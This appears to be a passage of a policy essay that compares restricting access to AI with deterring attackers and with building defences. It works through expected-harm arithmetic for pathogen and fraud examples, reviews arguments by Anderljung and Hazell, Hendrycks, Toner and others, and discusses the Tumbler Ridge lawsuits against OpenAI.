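Suppose someone wants to kill as many people as possible and does not fear prison. An attempt with a pathogen would have a 1% chance of killing a million people, for an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. An attempt with a simpler weapon would have a 90% chance of killing 20 people, for an expected toll of 18. In this case k is 18/10,000, or 0.0018.

If a restriction blocks half of the pathogen attempts and everyone it blocks switches to the simpler weapon, it still averts 49.9% of the expected deaths. That is about ten times as many deaths as stronger deterrence would prevent if it stopped 5% of these attackers.

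| | Fraud | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts blocked (r) | 60% | 50% |
| Share of blocked people who switch (v) | 90% | 100% |
| Relative harm of the alternative (k) | 0.9 | 0.0018 |
| Harm averted by restriction | 11% | 49.9% |
| Harm averted by stronger deterrence | 17% | 5% |

This restriction would increase the number of successful attacks. Of every 100 people it blocked, one would have succeeded with the pathogen and killed a million people. With simpler weapons, 90 of the 100 would succeed and kill 1,800 people in total. The public would see the additional attacks but not the epidemic that the restriction prevented, so a government that judged the policy by counting attacks would conclude that it had failed.

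### What reverses the result?

Restricting access loses most of its advantage over deterrence when an equally useful open-weight model is available. Suppose the restriction consists of refusals by the companies that run closed models, and 90% of the people they block switch to the open model. Those who switch are expected to kill as many people as before, so k is 1 for them. The restriction then averts only about 5% of the expected deaths, no more than deterrence does. If everyone switched, it would avert none. Controls on DNA and other materials would remain largely effective.

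The pathogen example also assumes that nobody could attempt the attack without AI. If people can, the nearest substitute for an attack with AI is the same attack without it. If AI makes success R times as likely, k for that substitute is 1/R. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, which would make k about 0.71. A restriction that blocked half of the attackers from using AI would then avert 14% of the expected deaths, assuming they all carried on without it. If AI made success ten times as likely, the restriction would avert 45%. So even when the potential harm is enormous, the case for restricting AI depends heavily on how much AI raises the chance of success.

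The benefit of a restriction also depends on whom it blocks. Novices who give up after a few refusals may be half of those who try but account for only a tenth of the expected deaths, because skilled and persistent people are more likely to succeed. Blocking all of these novices would avert at most 10% of those deaths. Deterrence has the same weakness, since it stops the least committed people first.

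### Counting the cost to everyone else

Restrictions also impose costs on people who mean no harm. Anderljung and Hazell propose judging this Misuse-Use Tradeoff by multiplying two ratios.

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

targetedness ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses caught ÷ average effect on uses caught)

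The value ratio is the total harm of misuse divided by the total benefit of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm that a restriction removes divided by the share of the benefit that it removes. Their product is the harm averted divided by the benefit lost, so a product above 1 means the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

Anderljung and Hazell's 2023 preprint defines targetedness inconsistently. The text divides the percentage loss of legitimate use by the percentage reduction in harm from misuse, but the equation inverts that ratio. The equation is the version that works, because it gives a better-targeted restriction a higher score.

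Suppose people ask a chatbot ten million biology questions a month, and ten of the questions come from someone planning an attack. A filter refuses 90% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the legitimate ones, so it stops nine dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that a legitimate user who is refused loses the whole benefit of an answer, worth $1 on average. Refusing a dangerous question prevents only half of the harm from it, because some attackers find the answer elsewhere.

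The targetedness ratio is (90 ÷ 1) × (0.5 ÷ 1), or 45. The value ratio depends on the expected harm from answering one dangerous question. Suppose an answer raises the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by one in a billion. That is 0.001 expected deaths, or $10,000 if we value a life at $10 million. The value ratio is then 0.01 and the product of the two ratios is 0.45, so the filter does more harm than good. If the answer raises the chance by one in 100 million, the product is 4.5 and the filter is worthwhile.

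Misuse is so rare that no experiment could tell those two probabilities apart. Supporters and opponents of the filter can therefore both back their positions with a reasonable calculation.

Making the filter more accurate is a more promising way to settle the question than refining the estimate of harm. Suppose the company exempts vetted scientists, which cuts the share of legitimate questions refused from 1% to 0.05% without letting more attackers through. The targetedness ratio rises from 45 to 900, and the product is 9 even with the lower probability. This gain in accuracy is the main advantage of managed access over a general refusal, although a real vetting scheme would admit some attackers and exclude some scientists who lack the right credentials.

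Real filters can be much less accurate than the one in the example. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text, which caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Its detection rate was about 3 times its false alarm rate, compared with 90 times in the example. The tool is old and had a different purpose, but it shows why developers need to measure false alarms as well as correct detections.

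The average benefit of $1 could also be far too low. If a filter delays work on a vaccine, one refusal might cost society thousands of dollars. Anderljung and Hazell add that keeping academics away from advanced models would make it harder for society to scrutinise those models. But preventing misuse can also make a technology more useful to everyone else. They cite an estimate that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it.

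### Who favours restriction, and for how long?

Hendrycks and colleagues would deter states but deny dangerous capabilities to terrorists. They argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a new pathogen. Operators of power and water systems may leave software unpatched for years because the systems cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Attacks with AI may also be harder to trace, which would weaken any threat of punishment.

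They therefore want governments to track advanced AI chips, developers to protect model weights, and companies to build safeguards that detect and prevent malicious use. They think technology that helps defenders more than attackers should spread widely, and would limit the spread only of technology that gives attackers a catastrophic advantage.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, apply a similar test to the publication of research. Some researchers want more restraint, while others think openness makes people aware of risks and helps those who work on defences. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible. By this test, publishing a flaw in a web browser that updates itself is easier to justify than publishing one in a water system that nobody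 can switch off.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their argument, Anderljung and Hazell prefer measures that act later, partly because early ones can block whole classes of legitimate use. A rule against any text about violence, for example, would also stop a model from analysing a violent novel. Their tests for restricting a capability are that the potential harm is severe, later measures are inadequate and the restriction is narrow.

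Fraud mostly fails these tests, because banks and email providers can stop many scams after the message has been written. Pathogens pass two of them, because the potential harm is severe and later measures are inadequate. Whether a restriction on pathogen work is narrow enough depends on how good the filter and vetting are. Anderljung and Hazell also consider a partial restriction worthwhile if it reduces the number of people able to do harm. That is a fair answer to the objection that skilled people will get around any control, but only if those people don't publish what they build.

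In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner accepts much of the case for restriction, including that AI could make massively harmful attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But Toner objects to the goal of indefinitely keeping such capabilities from spreading.

Toner argues that training the most advanced model costs more every year, so governments can watch the few organisations able to afford it. But once a model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. An ability that at first requires a world-class computing cluster may need only a gaming computer a couple of years later. A government trying to restrict that ability would have to monitor a growing number of people, with less and less success. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed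 for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

On this view, restricting access gives society an "adaptation buffer", a period in which it knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner supports limited measures to lengthen that period, including keeping new models private for a while.

For abilities that depend only on software, the short lag between closed and open models supports this argument. The argument is weaker for physical materials, and Toner includes DNA screening among the defences to build. Toner's remaining disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore mostly about how long restrictions on models can last. They could reply that a buffer of a year or two is of little use if the defences take ten years to build. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, and that AI could advance fast enough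 to make the strategy fail.

Other critics worry more about the people who would enforce the restrictions. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would hold enormous power and might use it to create a permanent authoritarian state. The blogger rejects the comparison with uranium, arguing that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can control it without monitoring people who use electricity. AI chips have countless uses, so strict control would intrude on nearly everyone. The blogger, who advised the American government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

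This is a strong objection to controlling all advanced computing, and a similarly strong one to the universal surveillance that Bostrom described. It is much weaker against a company that refuses some requests or a laboratory supplier that checks its customers. The blogger accepts this distinction and thinks some export controls and identity checks are justifiable.

The forum post *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk* also warns that if companies withhold their best models from the public but keep using them internally, outsiders get less warning of what is coming and less chance to scrutinise it. The post therefore recommends controlling physical materials first, giving defenders early access to new models, and planning for general release afterwards. It would set a higher bar for publishing a model's weights than for offering the model as a service, because nobody can reverse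 publication.

The post acknowledges that wide access to models would not necessarily spread power. If only a few companies can afford enough computing to run thousands of copies, they keep most of the advantage even when everyone can download the model. This weakens the argument that open weights protect against concentrated power, though researchers and small companies would still benefit from them.

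The post also describes how the American government used its export-control powers to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models after concerns about a weakness in their safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it had to restrict access for everyone. Better identity checks would have allowed a narrower restriction. People who fear broad restrictions therefore have some reason to accept identity checks, despite the loss of privacy.

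### How restriction can strengthen deterrence

A company that knows who its users are and keeps records can help the police identify offenders, which raises the chance of punishment. Anderljung and Hazell give this as one reason to offer a model only as a service. The company can log suspicious requests, and the police can use the logs to stop an attack in preparation or trace the attacker afterwards. Logging also interferes with legitimate use much less than refusing requests does, although users lose some privacy.

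In the fraud example, restriction averted 11% of the losses and doubling the chance of conviction averted 17%. Together they would avert 26% if they worked independently. But 54% of all attempts moved to other tools, where the company's logs could not help convict anyone. The combined benefit would therefore be smaller if the higher chance of conviction came from those logs.

Catching people also conflicts with deterring them. Anderljung and Hazell note that detection often works best when its details are secret, since drivers who know where the speed cameras are slow down only there. But a threat cannot deter people who have never heard of it. A company could partly resolve this by announcing that it keeps records and reports threats, without disclosing what triggers a review. The announcement would give people who fear punishment a reason to hold back, and the secrecy would make it harder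 for everyone else to avoid attention.

DNA screening also combines restriction with detection. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* explains that a supplier can refuse a suspicious customer's order and report the customer to the police. The report would do almost nothing to deter an attacker who does not fear prison, but it may lead to an arrest before the attack.

### Deterring the companies

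Companies are easier to deter than lone attackers because they have assets to lose and want to stay in business. Suppose a chatbot company faces a 10% chance each year of a mass killing for which a court would hold it liable, and could cut that chance to 5% by spending $50 million a year on reviewers. If the damages were $500 million, the reviewers would save it an expected $25 million a year, so a company that cared only about profit would not hire them. If the damages were $2 billion, the expected saving would be $100 million a year, and the same company would hire them.

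Anderljung and Hazell give a precedent from consumer finance. American law lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50. This leaves financial institutions with much of the cost of fraud and gives them a reason to invest in security, so the law did not have to deter thieves to reduce theft.

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are testing whether courts will hold a chatbot company responsible in a comparable way. Edelson, the law firm for some of the families, filed seven suits in a California federal court on 29 April (Edelson, 2026). The suits accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence, wrongful death, and aiding and abetting, and also make product liability claims. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the families base their case on OpenAI's failure to alert the police and on the allegation that it gave the attacker a dangerously defective version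 of ChatGPT.

Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September, according to Bond, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37. The province of British Columbia then sued over the same failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

OpenAI has filed dozens of motions arguing that the suits belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health care (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It also asked the court to keep the attacker's chat records sealed.

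*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 5 December 2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the conversations released. They may show whether ChatGPT gave the attacker tactical advice. The order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

The law on this question is unsettled. American courts do not usually require people to prevent a stranger's crime, but they make exceptions for some relationships, such as a therapist's relationship with a patient who threatens someone. The families must convince a court that OpenAI had a comparable duty, or that ChatGPT was a defective product. They must also show that OpenAI's conduct contributed to the deaths, which is difficult because nobody knows what the police would have done with a referral.

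A ruling that companies must report threats would encourage them to refer more users to the police, including many who are harmless. Some might also monitor less, if the duty covers only threats they have seen. Liability for a defective product would put more pressure on them to change what their models say. If courts accept OpenAI's constitutional argument, companies might face little liability for a chatbot's answers, though a claim that a company failed to call the police could perhaps survive because it concerns the company's own conduct.

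Liability is weakest against the largest harms. If an epidemic caused $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $500 billion, it could pay for only 5%. Its owners would have no financial reason to care about the remaining 95%. Governments can partly correct this by requiring safeguards and penalising companies that lack them, even if no harm has occurred. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users, so the threat of a lawsuit has to influence its decision to publish the model. That threat may not reach a developer in another country.

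### Reducing the harm an attack does

Societies can also make attacks less likely to succeed or less harmful when they do. In the formula, patching software lowers s, while vaccines and early detection of outbreaks lower D. These measures don't require identifying the attacker, and they work equally well whether the attacker used a closed model, an open model or no AI.

Improving the systems that screen incoming messages may be the best option against fraud. Anderljung and Hazell suggest it may do more against tailored phishing than any restriction on AI. A filter can examine the message and the sender's address regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the text.

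Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, and getting new defensive tools into wide use before attackers have comparable models. The suggestions for pandemics include vaccines and antiviral drugs that work on many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. Many of these measures would be useful even if no one attacked, because epidemics also arise naturally and software fails by accident. Restricting AI has no such benefit if the threat turns out to be exaggerated.

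The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses still have no cure, and that the United States failed to build a complete defence against nuclear missiles during the Cold War despite heavy investment. Even with a good vaccine, many people can die before enough of the population has received it.

Restriction can give these defences time to work. Suppose a restriction keeps a dangerous ability away from attackers for six months after it appears. If an adequate defence takes five years to build, the restriction cuts the period of danger from 60 months to 54, or by a tenth. If the defence takes one year, the restriction halves that period. A short delay therefore helps most when someone is already building the defence. IFP also presents screening as a way to gain time while defences improve.

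Defences may also deter by denial, because someone willing to die may still not want to spend a year on an attack that vaccines and rapid detection would probably contain.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, the effects of measures that act on different terms also multiply. If restriction halves the number of attempts, better security halves the chance of success and vaccines halve the deaths from each attack, expected harm falls by 88%. But each measure prevents less harm once the others are in place. The restriction would avert half of the original harm on its own but only an eighth if added after the other two, and it would burden legitimate users just as much. A restriction that is justified while a population has no vaccine may therefore stop being worthwhile once it has one.
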